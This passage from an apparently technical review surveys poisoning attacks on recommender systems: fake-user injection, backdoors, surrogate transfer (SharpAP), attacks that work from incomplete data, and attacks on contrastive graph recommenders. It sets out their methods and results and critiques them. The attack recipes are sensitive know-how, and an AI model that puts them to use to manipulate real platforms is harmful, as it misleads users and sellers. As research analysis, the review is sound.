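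The same measure fell by 26% to 31% under AutoAttack, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that many fake users damage a recommender. But Wu and colleagues saw little damage from fake users in their experiments, as did Tang and colleagues. These results would be consistent if Li and colleagues measured accuracy only for the target users, whose lists the attack had filled with other items.

They also tried giving each target item its own fake user, connected to as many as 20 fake items. This put slightly more target items into the lists but made recommendations much less accurate. They suggest that separate triggers interfere with one another and that message passing spreads the false information to unrelated users.

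### Who could plant the backdoor?

Li and colleagues call the generated embedding the fake user's "feature". An outsider cannot submit it, because the platform computes each account's embedding itself.

The difference matters because the fake user's edges have low weights. If the fake user has 20 interactions and the target item already has 24 from other users, the fake user's message to the item gets a weight of 1/√(20 × 25) ≈ 0.045. An embedding of length 1 would barely change the item's embedding, but one of length 22 would add a message of length about 1. The generator's formula sets no limit on this length. Ordinary training would base the account's embedding on its 20 interactions, without specifically moving it towards the target users.

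The attacker also has to control the training loss. According to *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, backdoors usually arise when a model's users don't fully control its training, for example because they adopt a model or dataset from someone else. But a shop can't adopt another company's LightGCN, because the lookup table has no rows for the shop's users and items. The attacker would more likely be an employee or contractor who trains the shop's model. That person could change the target items' embeddings directly, without any fake user. The backdoor would probably also disappear once the platform retrained the model with its normal loss, though Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

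Their comparison with the other attacks is therefore uneven, because the recommender isn't trained to respond to random fake accounts or to AutoAttack's. The near-perfect results show how much an insider could do with one account, but not whether an ordinary seller could do the same.

### Designing one profile with care

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) studies an attacker who can see everyone's ratings but knows nothing about the victim model. Its method, SUI-Attack, treats the fake user as a new node and generates the node's features and edges.

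The "features" here are ten statistics of the rating graph. They include the number of items a user has rated as a share of the catalogue, the share of those ratings that go to popular items, and the distance between the user's ratings and each item's average. The program builds the fake user in four steps:

1. It calculates the ten statistics for every real user and item. It then hides those of a random 10% and trains a graph neural network to reconstruct them.
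2. It uses the influence function to estimate how much each real user affects the recommender, and trains a second network to predict this influence from the ten statistics.
3. It starts the fake user's statistics at zero and lets the first network fill them in. Training pushes them towards values that the second network associates with high influence.
4. It compares the fake user's statistics with those of candidate items and connects the account to at most 50 of the best matches. The candidates are items that share a real user with the target, plus a sample of popular items.

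These steps share one training objective,

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}-\mathrm{IP}(x_v) ,
$$

where the first term is the same promotion loss that Tang and colleagues used, the second measures the reconstruction error, and IP is the predicted influence of a fake user with statistics x_v. On the Automotive dataset, replacing the statistics or the edges with random ones weakened the attack, and so did removing the influence term.

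The attacker uses the ten statistics only to choose edges and never sends them to the recommender, so a recommender that accepts only interactions can still receive the whole attack. However, seven of the ten depend on rating values. On a site that records only clicks, the program would have just three informative statistics, and Huang and Li did not test how well it works with those alone.

They drew five target items at random from each dataset and attacked seven recommenders. These are the HR@50 values for LightGCN:

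| | Tools & Home Improvement | Last.fm | Automotive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1,208 | 1,892 | 2,928 |
| One fake user, SUI-Attack | 2.3% | 26.6% | 16.2% |
| One fake user, best other design | 0 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 50 fake users, SUI-Attack | 3.4% | 37.6% | 19.1% |
| 50 fake users, best other design | 15.1% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The 15.1% is for the bandwagon recipe and may be a misprint, because Huang and Li use 5.3% as the best value when they calculate one of their ratios from these results.

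On Last.fm, one fake account put the target in about 500 people's recommendation lists, 71% of the number reached by 50 accounts. By comparison, each voucher on Gowalla reached about three other users after retraining.

Huang and Li don't report the hit ratios before the attack, so some of these users may have seen the items anyway. With one fake user, the weakest of the other designs had hit ratios of 1% on Last.fm and zero on Automotive, which suggests that LightGCN rarely recommended these items before the attack. On Tools & Home Improvement, however, one fake user with a random profile gave an HR@50 of 30.1% against NCF, a neural recommender without a graph. A random profile is unlikely to have that much effect, so NCF was probably already recommending the items widely.

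Five target items are also very few. If the reported figures are averages, one item that reached every user would contribute 20 percentage points. With a single fake account against NGCF, another design did better than this method on two of the three datasets.

### Taking a detour through an easier item

IndirectAD, by Mao and colleagues, works on the assumption that some items are much easier to promote than others. Suppose a seller wants campers to see an unknown lamp. A well-liked tent is easier to promote to them, so the fake accounts promote the tent and also interact with the lamp. A recommender that learns from shared customers will then treat the two products as related, so promoting the tent also helps promote the lamp. Mao and colleagues call the tent the trigger item, but it is an ordinary product and the platform trains its model as usual, so the term does not refer to a backdoor.

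To choose the trigger item, the attacker trains a surrogate and tries one step of optimisation for each candidate. The item whose promotion loss falls most becomes the trigger. The attacker then fills the fake profiles with random items, adds both trigger and target to each, and adjusts the profiles by projected gradient descent to reduce

$$
\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{trigger}} .
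$$

The default α is 0.5, but values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave almost the same result. This suggests that putting the two items together in the profiles matters more than the balance between the two losses. In another test, the attacker chose a trigger that already ranked higher for the target users than for everyone else. This simple rule worked about half as well against matrix factorisation, but still beat promoting the target item directly.

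The smallest budget was 0.05%. Mao and colleagues planned the attacks on half of each dataset's users and calculated the budget from that half, then trained the victims on everyone. A budget of 0.05% therefore meant five fake accounts on Amazon Books, which has 21,965 users, and a single account on MovieLens. The surrogate was a matrix factorisation model. The table gives HR@20 on Amazon Books among a cluster of users with similar tastes, and "direct" means Tang and colleagues' attack:

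| Victim model | No attack | Direct, 5 accounts | IndirectAD, 5 accounts | Direct, 10 accounts | IndirectAD, 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0 | 0 | 0.38% | 0 | 1.14% |
| ItemAE | 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 0 | 0.76% |
| Mult-VAE | 0 | 0 | 0.48% | 0.10% | 0.76% |

ItemAE and Mult-VAE are neural networks that compress and reconstruct interaction records. None of the three victim models is a graph recommender. In LightGCN, the trigger would act like a well-chosen filler item that all the fake accounts share. The detour could plausibly work there too, but the experiments don't test this.

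These percentages represent very few people. All the values in the table are multiples of about 0.095%, or one in 1,050. If the cluster had 1,050 members, five fake accounts reached at most five people and ten reached at most twelve. By the same reasoning, 15 fake accounts on Steam, a games platform, reached seven or eight people.

Reaching a mixed audience was harder. When the target users were a random third of the platform, five fake accounts raised HR@20 under matrix factorisation from zero to 0.012%, or less than one person. Mult-VAE was easier to influence, with HR@20 reaching 0.33%, or roughly 24 people if the group included a third of all 21,965 users.

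On MovieLens, the gains were hard to distinguish from chance. The unattacked Mult-VAE had an HR@20 of 6.41% in one set of runs and 7.04% in the other. Three fake accounts raised the first figure to 6.72%, which is still below the second.

The advantage over direct promotion also varies between tests. In a later experiment on Amazon Books, again with matrix factorisation and randomly chosen target users, the direct attack no longer failed:

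| Budget | Direct | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.31% ± 0.03 | 0.74% ± 0.07 |
| 0.05% | 0.15% ± 0.03 | 0.19% ± 0.05 |

The detour more than doubled the audience with ten accounts, but with five the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. A version that put trigger and target together in only 70% of the fake profiles did better, at 0.27% ± 0.05, but that result is also uncertain with so few accounts.

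### What a small budget costs

An attacker can use fewer accounts, but each method has limitations. The backdoor requires control over the platform's training and reaches only a chosen group of users. IndirectAD requires only part of the interaction data and a few ordinary accounts, but it reaches hardly any users at the smallest budgets. SUI-Attack offers the best evidence that an outsider could promote an item in LightGCN with one account, if they can see all the ratings.

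That evidence comes from very small datasets, where one account can connect to a large share of users. On Last.fm, an average item has 15 users, so 50 such filler items connect a fake account to at most about 750 people, or 39% of users. On Gowalla, 50 average items connect it to at most about 1,250 people, or 4%. On a platform with a million users and equally popular items, the share would be about 0.1%. More popular filler items and longer paths would reach more people, but affect each one less.

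A single account among Last.fm's 1,892 users is 0.05%, the same share as IndirectAD's smallest budget. If the effect depends on the share of fake users rather than their number, an attacker would need about 500 accounts to repeat the Last.fm result among a million users. Huang and Li's experiments can't show whether it does, because their largest dataset has fewer than 3,000 users.

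## How strong is the attack when the attacker does not know the model?

Platforms rarely publish their recommendation algorithms, so fake users designed on a surrogate model also have to work on a victim model that may be quite different. Researchers call this transfer. RevAdv, the attack by Tang and colleagues, relies on transfer, as do most later gradient-based attacks.

### Why fake users lose strength on another model

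The usual surrogate is WRMF, short for weighted regularised matrix factorisation, which has its own training loss:

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{u,i}c_{ui}\,\bigl(r_{ui}-e_u^{T}e_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\Bigl(\sum_u\lVert e_u\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert e_i\rVert^2\Bigr).
$$

Here r is an entry of R, and the weight c differs between 1s and 0s. WRMF is trained to predict the 0s and 1s themselves, not just to rank items as BPR does. It also lacks LightGCN's message passing, which gives less weight to each edge of a more active account. Profiles that work against WRMF may therefore not work against LightGCN.

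In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (April 2026), Xie, Yang and colleagues planned the RevAdv attack on WRMF and counted the users who saw at least one of five target films in their top 10. The attack raised this number by 32% when the victim was also WRMF, but by only 22% for LightGCN and 16% for matrix factorisation trained with BPR ("BPR" below). They describe the problem as overfitting, since the fake users depend too much on details of one model.

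### Planning against the worst nearby model

Their method, SharpAP, designs the fake users for a model on which they currently work badly. Ideally, the attacker would search all models that fit the data well and pick the one that resists the attack most. That would take far too long, so SharpAP looks only at small changes to the surrogate's embeddings. Write θ for these embeddings, δ for the change and $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ for the attack loss, which falls as the targets' scores rise. The attacker's problem then has three levels:

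$$
\min_{R_f}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^{*}+\delta)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(\theta;R,R_f).
$$

The program repeats three steps:

1. It trains the surrogate on the real interactions R and the fake ones R_f.
2. It moves the trained embeddings a distance of at most ε in the direction that hurts the attack most.
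3. It adjusts the fake profiles so that they work better on the moved embeddings.

To find the direction, SharpAP uses the gradient g of the attack loss with respect to the embeddings and takes a single step,

$$
\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.
$$

If g is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with ε = 0.05 the step is (0.03, 0.04). The formula printed in the paper multiplies by the length instead of dividing by it. This is probably a misprint, because it would give a step of (0.75, 1), whose length is 25 times the limit ε.

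The third step uses projected gradient descent:

$$
R_f\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\Bigl(R_f-\eta\,\nabla_{R_f}\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big|_{\theta^{*}+\hat\delta}\Bigr).
$$

Here η is the step size. The projection sets the N largest values in each fake profile to 1 and the rest to 0, where N is the average number of interactions per real user. Only the move in step 2 differs from the earlier loop, so other gradient attacks can use it too. Adding it to RevAdv increased the running time on MovieLens-1M from 465 to 483 seconds.

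Suppose one set of fake users, A, has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate and a gradient of length 20, and another set, B, has a loss of 1.5 and a gradient of length 2. RevAdv would choose A because its loss is lower. SharpAP compares the losses after a step of size ε. With ε = 0.05, the step raises A's loss by about 0.05 × 20 = 1, to 2.0, and B's by about 0.1, to 1.6, so SharpAP would choose B.

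### Are the surrogate and the victim close together?

Xie and colleagues support the method with a bound on the attack loss for a victim with embeddings θ_v:

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\theta_v)\le\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^{*})+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^{*})\rVert+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 ,
$$

where β limits how fast the gradient can change. An ordinary attack reduces only the loss on the surrogate. SharpAP also reduces the gradient's length, which measures how sharply the loss rises nearby.

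The bound holds only if the victim's embeddings lie within ε of the surrogate's. Xie and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because both models learn from the same interactions, so their embeddings should end up in a fairly small region of the space.

WRMF's loss gives a reason to doubt this. It depends only on the inner products and lengths of the embeddings, and neither changes if all embeddings rotate together. A user at (1, 0) and an item at (0.8, 0.6) have a score of 0.8. After a quarter turn they are at (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the score is still 0.8, but the user has moved by 1.41. Two training runs from different random starts can therefore make identical predictions with embeddings that are far apart. Rotating all embeddings together also leaves the losses of BPR and LightGCN unchanged.

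The allowed distance is also tiny. Xie and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for the whole table of embeddings, which has 9,306 rows on MovieLens-1M, including fake users. If every row moved equally, each would move by about 0.0005. The embeddings of two separately trained models almost certainly differ by more than that.

Rotation alone does not necessarily defeat the argument, because the attack loss also depends only on inner products, which rotation preserves. One could rotate the victim's embeddings to match the surrogate's as closely as possible and then measure the distance between them. For LightGCN, these would have to be the final embeddings after message passing. But the paper reports no such measurements, and the comparison is impossible if the victim's embeddings have a different number of dimensions. A much larger ε might cover the real distance, but the bound would then be too loose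 to be useful.

SharpAP may still work for the simpler reason that it avoids fake profiles whose success depends on very precise embeddings. Xie and colleagues found that when they randomly changed the surrogate's embeddings, the attack loss changed more smoothly with SharpAP. However, real victims may differ from the surrogate in other ways, so the attack's performance on other models is better evidence.

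### A comparison under equal conditions

For each dataset, Xie and colleagues added 1% fake users, planned the attack on WRMF and retrained each victim on the poisoned data. They drew five target items at random and counted a hit if at least one of them appeared in a user's top 20. The results are averages over ten runs with different targets and random starts. The numbers of real users were 6,014 on MovieLens-1M, 13,149 on a filtered version of Gowalla and 52,643 on Amazon-Book. These are the HR@20 values:

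| Dataset | Victim | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| MovieLens-1M | LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| Gowalla | WRMF | 1.19% | 1.35% | 1.42% |
| Gowalla | BPR | 1.45% | 1.60% | 1.89% |
| Gowalla | LightGCN | 0.99% | 1.65% | 2.13% |
| Amazon-Book | WRMF | 0.162% | 0.182% | 0.193% |
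| Amazon-Book | BPR | 0.116% | 0.125% | 0.140% |
| Amazon-Book | LightGCN | 0.158% | 0.170% | 0.188% |

For LightGCN, the gains over no attack were:

| Dataset | Fake users | Attack | Ratio | Extra users per hundred | Extra users in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 60 | RevAdv | 1.18 | 0.74 | 45 |
| MovieLens-1M | 60 | with SharpAP | 1.54 | 2.25 | 135 |
| Gowalla | 131 | RevAdv | 1.67 | 0.66 | 87 |
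| Gowalla | 131 | with SharpAP | 2.15 | 1.14 | 150 |
| Amazon-Book | 526 | RevAdv | 1.08 | 0.01 | 7 |
| Amazon-Book | 526 | with SharpAP | 1.19 | 0.03 | 16 |

On MovieLens-1M, each fake account gained about two extra users across all five targets combined. On Amazon-Book, 526 fake accounts made about 30,000 interactions and gained 16 users. Amazon-Book has 28 times as many items as MovieLens-1M competing for the same 20 places in each user's recommendation list.

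SharpAP helped most on models other than the surrogate. On MovieLens-1M, it improved on RevAdv by 5% for WRMF, 30% for BPR and 31% for LightGCN. Xie and colleagues also mention gains of 27% for WRMF and 48% for BPR relative to no attack. SharpAP also strengthened RevAdv against two graph models that use contrastive learning.

An attack can be stronger on a model other than the one used to plan it. On Gowalla, RevAdv raised the hit ratio by 13% for WRMF, its surrogate model, and by 67% for LightGCN. Fake users with mostly random items and a few popular ones also had a larger effect on LightGCN, raising its hit ratio from 0.99% to 1.32%, compared with 1.19% to 1.23% for WRMF. LightGCN seems to have been easier to manipulate in general on this dataset, and that seems to have mattered more than its differences from the surrogate.

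Results also varied between runs. LightGCN's hit ratio on MovieLens-1M without an attack was 4.17% ± 0.7, so the variation was about as large as RevAdv's average gain. Some of this variation must come from the target items, which changed from run to run. An average over ten runs is more reliable than any single run, but a real attacker has only one set of targets and one victim.

Random targets may also misrepresent what the owner of an obscure item could achieve. In a separate test on MovieLens-1M, Xie and colleagues drew targets from either the most popular fifth of the films or the rest. With SharpAP, LightGCN's HR@20 rose from 8.13% to 13.26% for popular films and from 0.46% to 0.88% for the others. The rate for the less popular films nearly doubled, but 60 fake accounts reached only about 25 more people.

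### Does it help to guess the right kind of model?

An attacker who suspects that the platform uses LightGCN could choose it as the surrogate. Xie and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-1M:

| Victim | RevAdv, WRMF surrogate | RevAdv, LightGCN surrogate | SharpAP, WRMF surrogate | SharpAP, LightGCN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 7.43% | 7.03% | 7.83% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 3.33% | 3.11% | 4.34% | 4.34% |
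| LightGCN | 4.91% | 5.32% | 6.42% | 6.08% |

Switching RevAdv's surrogate to LightGCN gained the attack 0.41 more users per hundred against LightGCN but weakened it against the other two models. Xie and colleagues suggest that the fake users had been fitted to peculiarities of LightGCN's message passing. With SharpAP, the LightGCN surrogate did slightly worse than the WRMF surrogate, even against LightGCN.

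The SharpAP figures need some caution because the results for WRMF and for BPR are the same to four decimal places with either surrogate. Different surrogates should lead to different fake users, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

### Concentrating on users who are easier to win

SharpAP changes the model that the attacker plans against, while *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Li, Di and Chen, 2022) changes which users the attacker tries to reach. Li, Di and Chen found that, on a small MovieLens dataset, RevAdv's gradients were largest for users with the lowest scores for the target item, the problem that led Wang, Liu and Shen to use a mask. Many of RevAdv's fake users also resembled the same community of real users, so the attack did little to promote the item outside that community.

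Their attack, DADA, ignores users who already have the target item in their list. For each of the others it tries to increase

$$
-\ln(1-b_1\hat y_{ut})+\lambda\,\sigma\bigl(b_2(\hat y_{ut}-\hat y^{0}_{ut}-c)\bigr),
$$

where ŷ⁰ is the score before the attack, c is the smallest change in score among all users, and b₁, b₂ and λ are positive settings. The logarithm gives more weight to users who already have a high score for the target. With b₁ = 1, a user with a score of 0.8 has four times as much influence on the gradient as one with a score of 0.2. The σ part favours users whose scores the attack has raised least so far, which spreads the effect over more communities.

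With 1% fake users on MovieLens-1M, LightGCN's HR@10 rose from 2.57% to 3.18% under RevAdv and to 3.62% under DADA. More recent tests by Xie and colleagues support this ranking. Without SharpAP, DADA was the strongest attack they tried on LightGCN, with an HR@20 of 5.39% on MovieLens-1M and 1.98% on Gowalla. Adding SharpAP raised these to 6.04% and 2.14%.

### When the attacker sees only part of the data

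All these attackers had the complete interaction data. Li, Di and Chen consider this realistic because people's behaviour is often visible on open platforms. But *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) describes existing attacks as far from practical, mainly because most need data that real attackers can't get. *Spattack* (2025) also describes such access as often unrealistic, since user data may be private or spread over many devices.

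Missing data make it harder to choose filler items. If a camper's purchases are missing from the attacker's copy, the surrogate learns that this person is not interested in camping. *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) presents RAPU, an attack designed for this situation. RAPU also allows for false entries, which a platform might add to protect its users' privacy.

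The main version, RAPU-G, estimates how many interactions are missing or false for each user and each item, and compares every record with the surrogate's own prediction to decide how much weight the record gets in the surrogate's training. With the initial settings for MovieLens, the paper's formulas give a pair marked 0 a weight of about 0.02 if the surrogate predicts 0.9, and about 0.68 if it predicts 0. This protects the surrogate from bad data, but it could also keep the surrogate from correcting its early mistakes.

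A faster version, RAPU-R, avoids repeated training by working backwards. It first calculates where the target item's embedding should move so that the model recommends the item to real users, then what kind of fake user would move it there, and finally which filler items would produce such a fake user. It searches only the most popular tenth of items, since these usually still have enough records for reliable embeddings. RAPU-R ran more than ten times faster than RevAdv.

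In the main test, the attacker's data contained 90% of the real interactions, plus false ones equal to another 10%. The surrogate was WRMF, and a hit again meant that any of five random targets appeared in a user's list. The table gives HR@50 with 1% fake users, which means nine accounts on MovieLens-100K and 80 on Amazon Instant Video:

| Design | MovieLens, WRMF | MovieLens, LightGCN | Amazon, WRMF | Amazon, LightGCN |
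|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.41% | 6.79% | 0.74% | 2.28% |
| Random | 6.04% | 7.27% | 7.09% | 6.74% |
| RevAdv | 7.19% | 7.75% | 9.13% | 15.41% |
| RAPU-G | 7.79% | 8.56% | 10.87% | 18.08% |
| RAPU-R | 8.43% | 7.93% | 10.45% | 13.33% |

RAPU-G beat RevAdv in all four columns, but RevAdv still worked with imperfect data. On Amazon, RAPU-G gained about 1,270 extra users through LightGCN, or 16 per hundred. The average item there has only eight interactions, and this sparsity helped the attacker, as it did in Fang and colleagues' tests.

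RAPU's advantage seems to come from handling bad data. When Xie and colleagues gave both attacks the complete data, RAPU and RevAdv were almost equal on LightGCN: RAPU reached 5.03% and RevAdv 4.91% on MovieLens-1M, and 1.64% and 1.65% on Gowalla. In a test by Zhang, Tian and colleagues with 20% false entries, RevAdv did about as well as much simpler attacks on WRMF, while RAPU-G stayed clearly ahead.

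However, an attacker with 90% of a platform's interactions still knows a great deal. The experiment also removed interactions at random, so the attacker still had some data on nearly every user. An attacker who collects public profiles would more likely have complete histories for some users and nothing for the rest, which could make the attack harder.

### Learning from a site's own recommendations

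An attacker with no interaction data can still build a surrogate from the recommendations that a site shows to ordinary visitors, as Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) did in *Reverse Attack*. On a shop's website, their program opens a random product page, records the list of similar products, and follows one of them, usually one near the top, to the next page. On a site that gives only personal recommendations, the attacker opens accounts, rates items and records what the site suggests.

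The surrogate learns a vector for each item. If item j appears in the list for item i and item k does not, training makes i's vector more similar to j's than to k's. Other parts of the loss use positions and ratings.

To plan the attack, the program moves the vectors so that the target items become similar to many others, with a penalty for large moves. It then estimates which item pairs users would have to choose together more often to produce these vectors. Each fake user clicks 10 such pairs and 30 popular filler items.

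Zhang, Yuan and colleagues collected lists from four real websites, at no more than four requests a minute. At that speed, 50,000 page visits would take about nine days. They then compared each item's nearest neighbours in the surrogate with the site's recommendations:

| Website | Items collected | Share of the site's top 10 reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 97% |
| Airbnb, New York City | 10,000 | 94% |
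| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 81% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | 80% |
| Amazon, all products | 50,000 | 74% |
| NetEase Music | 10,000 | 81% (top 5) |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | 79% |

An outsider can copy much of what a commercial site recommends, at least within a small category. But the test items came from the collected data, so the surrogate model may have memorized some of the lists. Copying current recommendations is also easier than predicting how they would change after thousands of fake clicks.

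For ethical reasons, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues did not attack the websites. They ran the attacks on stored datasets, with recommenders they had trained themselves. Their hit ratio is the share of places in the top-10 lists that target items fill, so it isn't comparable with the other figures in this section. With 1% fake users against matrix factorisation trained with BPR, the results were:

| Attack | Knowledge | MovieLens-100K | Amazon digital music |
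|---|---|---|---|
| Random | items only | 0.97% | 0.94% |
| Surrogate built from recommendations | none in advance | 4.53% | 3.97% |
| Best attack with full knowledge | data and algorithm | 6.01% | 8.67% |

Without any inside knowledge, the attack kept about three quarters of the best result on MovieLens and just under half on Amazon.

The only graph recommender in these tests was KGCN, which also uses a graph of facts about the items. With 1% fake users, target items filled 11.7% of the places in the recommendation lists on MovieLens-100K, compared with 1.3% for random fake users, and 16.3% compared with 2.4% on Amazon digital music. The extra facts did not prevent the attack, but KGCN differs too much from LightGCN for us to predict from these results how a recommender with only interaction data would respond.

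## Does contrastive learning make graph recommenders easier to attack?

Adding contrastive learning to LightGCN usually makes its recommendations more accurate, but may also make it easier to attack. In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) added fake users with random histories to two datasets. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but four contrastive recommenders recommended the target items to more people than plain LightGCN did. Tests from 2026 mostly suggest the opposite.

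### What the contrastive loss adds to LightGCN

SGL, SimGCL and XSimGCL all keep LightGCN's message passing and train it on the sum of two losses, the usual BPR loss and λ times a contrastive loss. For the second loss, the software makes two slightly different versions, or views, of each node's embedding and scales them to length 1. With z′ and z″ for the two views, the loss is

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{cl}}=-\sum_{i}\ln\frac{e^{\,z_i'^{T}z_i''/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,z_i'^{T}z_j''/\tau}} ,
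$$

where j runs over the nodes in the current training batch and τ is a setting, often 0.2. Researchers call this loss InfoNCE. It falls when the two views of a node agree and when different nodes point in different directions. Suppose the two views of a tent are identical and the batch contains one other item. If that item's similarity to the tent is 0.9, the tent adds 0.47 to the loss, but if the similarity is 0, it adds only 0.007. Training therefore pushes the two items apart, even if the same people bought both.

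SGL makes its views by deleting random edges or nodes from the graph and passing messages over the resulting copies. *Are Graph Augmentations Necessary?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimGCL, which leaves the graph unchanged and makes its views by adding random noise to the embeddings at each layer. The noise has a fixed length ε, typically 0.1, and the same signs as the embedding, so (0.6, −0.8) might become (0.68, −0.86). *XSimGCL* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) simplified this further by comparing each node's final embedding with its embedding from an earlier layer. XSimGCL runs the message passing once per batch, whereas SimGCL runs it three times.

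Altering the views contributes less to accuracy than pushing the embeddings of different nodes apart. Yu, Chen and colleagues tested SGL with two identical views and got a recall@20 of 0.0671 on Yelp2018, compared with 0.0675 for SGL with deleted edges and 0.0639 for LightGCN. SimGCL reached 0.0721. A model trained on the contrastive loss alone reached only 0.0245, because that loss does not pull users toward the items they chose.

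### Where unpopular items end up

BPR training pulls users towards the items they have chosen, so it pulls many users towards popular items. Message passing strengthens this effect. Unpopular items appear mostly as items that users did not choose, so training pushes them away from users.

Yu, Xia and colleagues plotted samples of popular and unpopular items and of active and inactive users in two dimensions. In LightGCN, users gathered around the popular items, and only a few were near the unpopular ones. With a contrastive loss, users and items were spread more evenly. Yu, Chen and colleagues reported that all the accuracy gains of SimGCL, which uses a contrastive loss, came from less popular items, while LightGCN remained the best at recommending the most popular 5% of items on two of three datasets.

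Wang, Yin and colleagues argue that spreading embeddings out evenly also helps attackers, whose target items are usually unpopular and start far from most users. However, it helps all the other unpopular items too, and they compete with the target for a fixed number of recommendation slots. On DouBan, a dataset of 2,831 users and 36,821 items, the target items had an HR@50 of 0.01% in SGL and 0.02% in SimGCL before any attack, compared with 0.14% for an average item. Contrastive learning alone didn't get the target items recommended to many users, so the argument depends on fake users having more effect once the embeddings are spread out.

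### The spectral argument

To explain the effect, Wang, Yin and colleagues look at the singular values of the embedding matrix Z, which has one row for each user and each item. Singular values measure how far the embeddings extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix's spectrum is the list of these values from largest to smallest.

If three of four length-1 embeddings are at (1, 0) and the fourth is at (0, 1), the squared singular values are 3 and 1, so the first direction dominates. If two are at each point, both squared values are 2 and the spectrum is flat. For N embeddings of length 1, the squared values always add up to N, so when the first is smaller, the others add up to more.

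The argument then has three steps:

1. Minimising the contrastive loss makes the spectrum flatter, or "smoother".
2. A flatter spectrum means that the embeddings use more directions and spread out.
3. Once they have spread out, a target item can come near more users.

For the first step, the paper proves an upper bound on the contrastive loss. With σ′ and σ″ for the singular values of the two views and τ set to 1, it is

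$$
\mathcal L_{\text{cl}}<N\max_j\sigma_j'\sigma_j''-\sum_j\sigma_j'\sigma_j''+N\ln N .
$$

The proof assumes that the two views are nearly the same. If they are identical, the middle term equals N, so the only way to lower the bound is to reduce the largest singular value.

Wang, Yin and colleagues treat minimising the loss as equivalent to minimising this bound, but the bound is too loose for that. DouBan has N = 39,652 users and items, and each embedding has 64 numbers, so the largest squared singular value is at least 39,652/64 ≈ 620 and the bound is at least 629 per node. With identical views, the loss is at most ln N, or about 10.6 per node, whatever the singular values are.

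There is a more direct reason to expect a flatter spectrum. The average squared similarity between two nodes, counting each node's similarity to itself, is exactly

$$
\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_j\sigma_j^4 ,
$$

which is 0.625 in the uneven example and 0.5 in the even one. A loss that penalises similarity between different nodes will tend to reduce this number. Measurements agree. In a follow-up, *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that LightGCN's singular values dropped sharply after the first few on DouBan, Epinions and Gowalla, and fell more gradually with a contrastive loss.

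The third step is the weakest, because a flat spectrum shows that the model uses all directions equally, but not which items are near which users. In the even example, the two embeddings at (1, 0) could be campers and the two at (0, 1) unpopular novels. The spectrum is perfectly flat, yet both novels score 0 for both campers.

### An attack that flattens the spectrum

Wang, Yin and colleagues built the CLeaR attack on this argument. It is designed to spread the embeddings further while promoting the target items. Like the earlier gradient-based attacks, it alternates between training the recommender and adjusting the fake users. In the main version, the attacker has full access to the model.

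The first of its two objectives rewards a flatter spectrum. Computing all the singular values in every round would be slow and numerically unstable, so CLeaR estimates only the dominant direction. It starts with a random vector V and computes V′ = ZᵀZV, which stretches V most along the directions with the largest singular values. In the uneven example, (1, 1) becomes (3, 1). The attack then maximises

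$$
\mathcal L_D=-\frac{\lVert ZV'V'^{T}\rVert}{\lVert V'\rVert^2} ,
$$

which is highest when little of Z lies along that direction.

The second objective compares each target item's score with that of the last ordinary item on a user's recommendation list. If x is the target's score minus the other item's, the user adds x to the objective when the target is ahead and eˣ − 1 when it is behind. A small increase in x counts about 18 times as much at x = −0.1 as at x = −3. Among users who don't yet have the target on their list, CLeaR therefore favors those closest to getting it, as Wang, Liu and Shen's mask was meant to do. But users who already have the target on their list still get the most weight.

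CLeaR maximises the first objective plus α times the second. Each fake user interacts with all the target items, and the attack assigns that user's remaining interactions to the items that have the largest optimised values.

### What CLeaR achieved

The researchers drew ten target items from the least popular 80% of each catalogue and added 1% fake users. They limited each fake user to the average number of interactions per real user, and compared CLeaR with eight other attacks, including PoisonRec and GSPAttack. These are average HR@50 values over ten runs:

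| Dataset | Attack | LightGCN | SGL | SimGCL | XSimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | Random | 0.10% | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.59% |
| DouBan | Best of the eight | 0.16% | 0.69% | 1.19% | 0.72% |
| DouBan | CLeaR | 0.23% | 1.01% | 1.59% | 1.00% |
| Epinions | Random | 0.42% | 1.51% | 1.17% | 1.61% |
| Epinions | Best of the eight | 0.93% | 2.89% | 3.11% | 4.58% |
| Epinions | CLeaR | 0.95% | 4.15% | 3.42% | 4.70% |
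| MovieLens-1M | Random | 0.20% | 0.21% | 0.40% | 0.34% |
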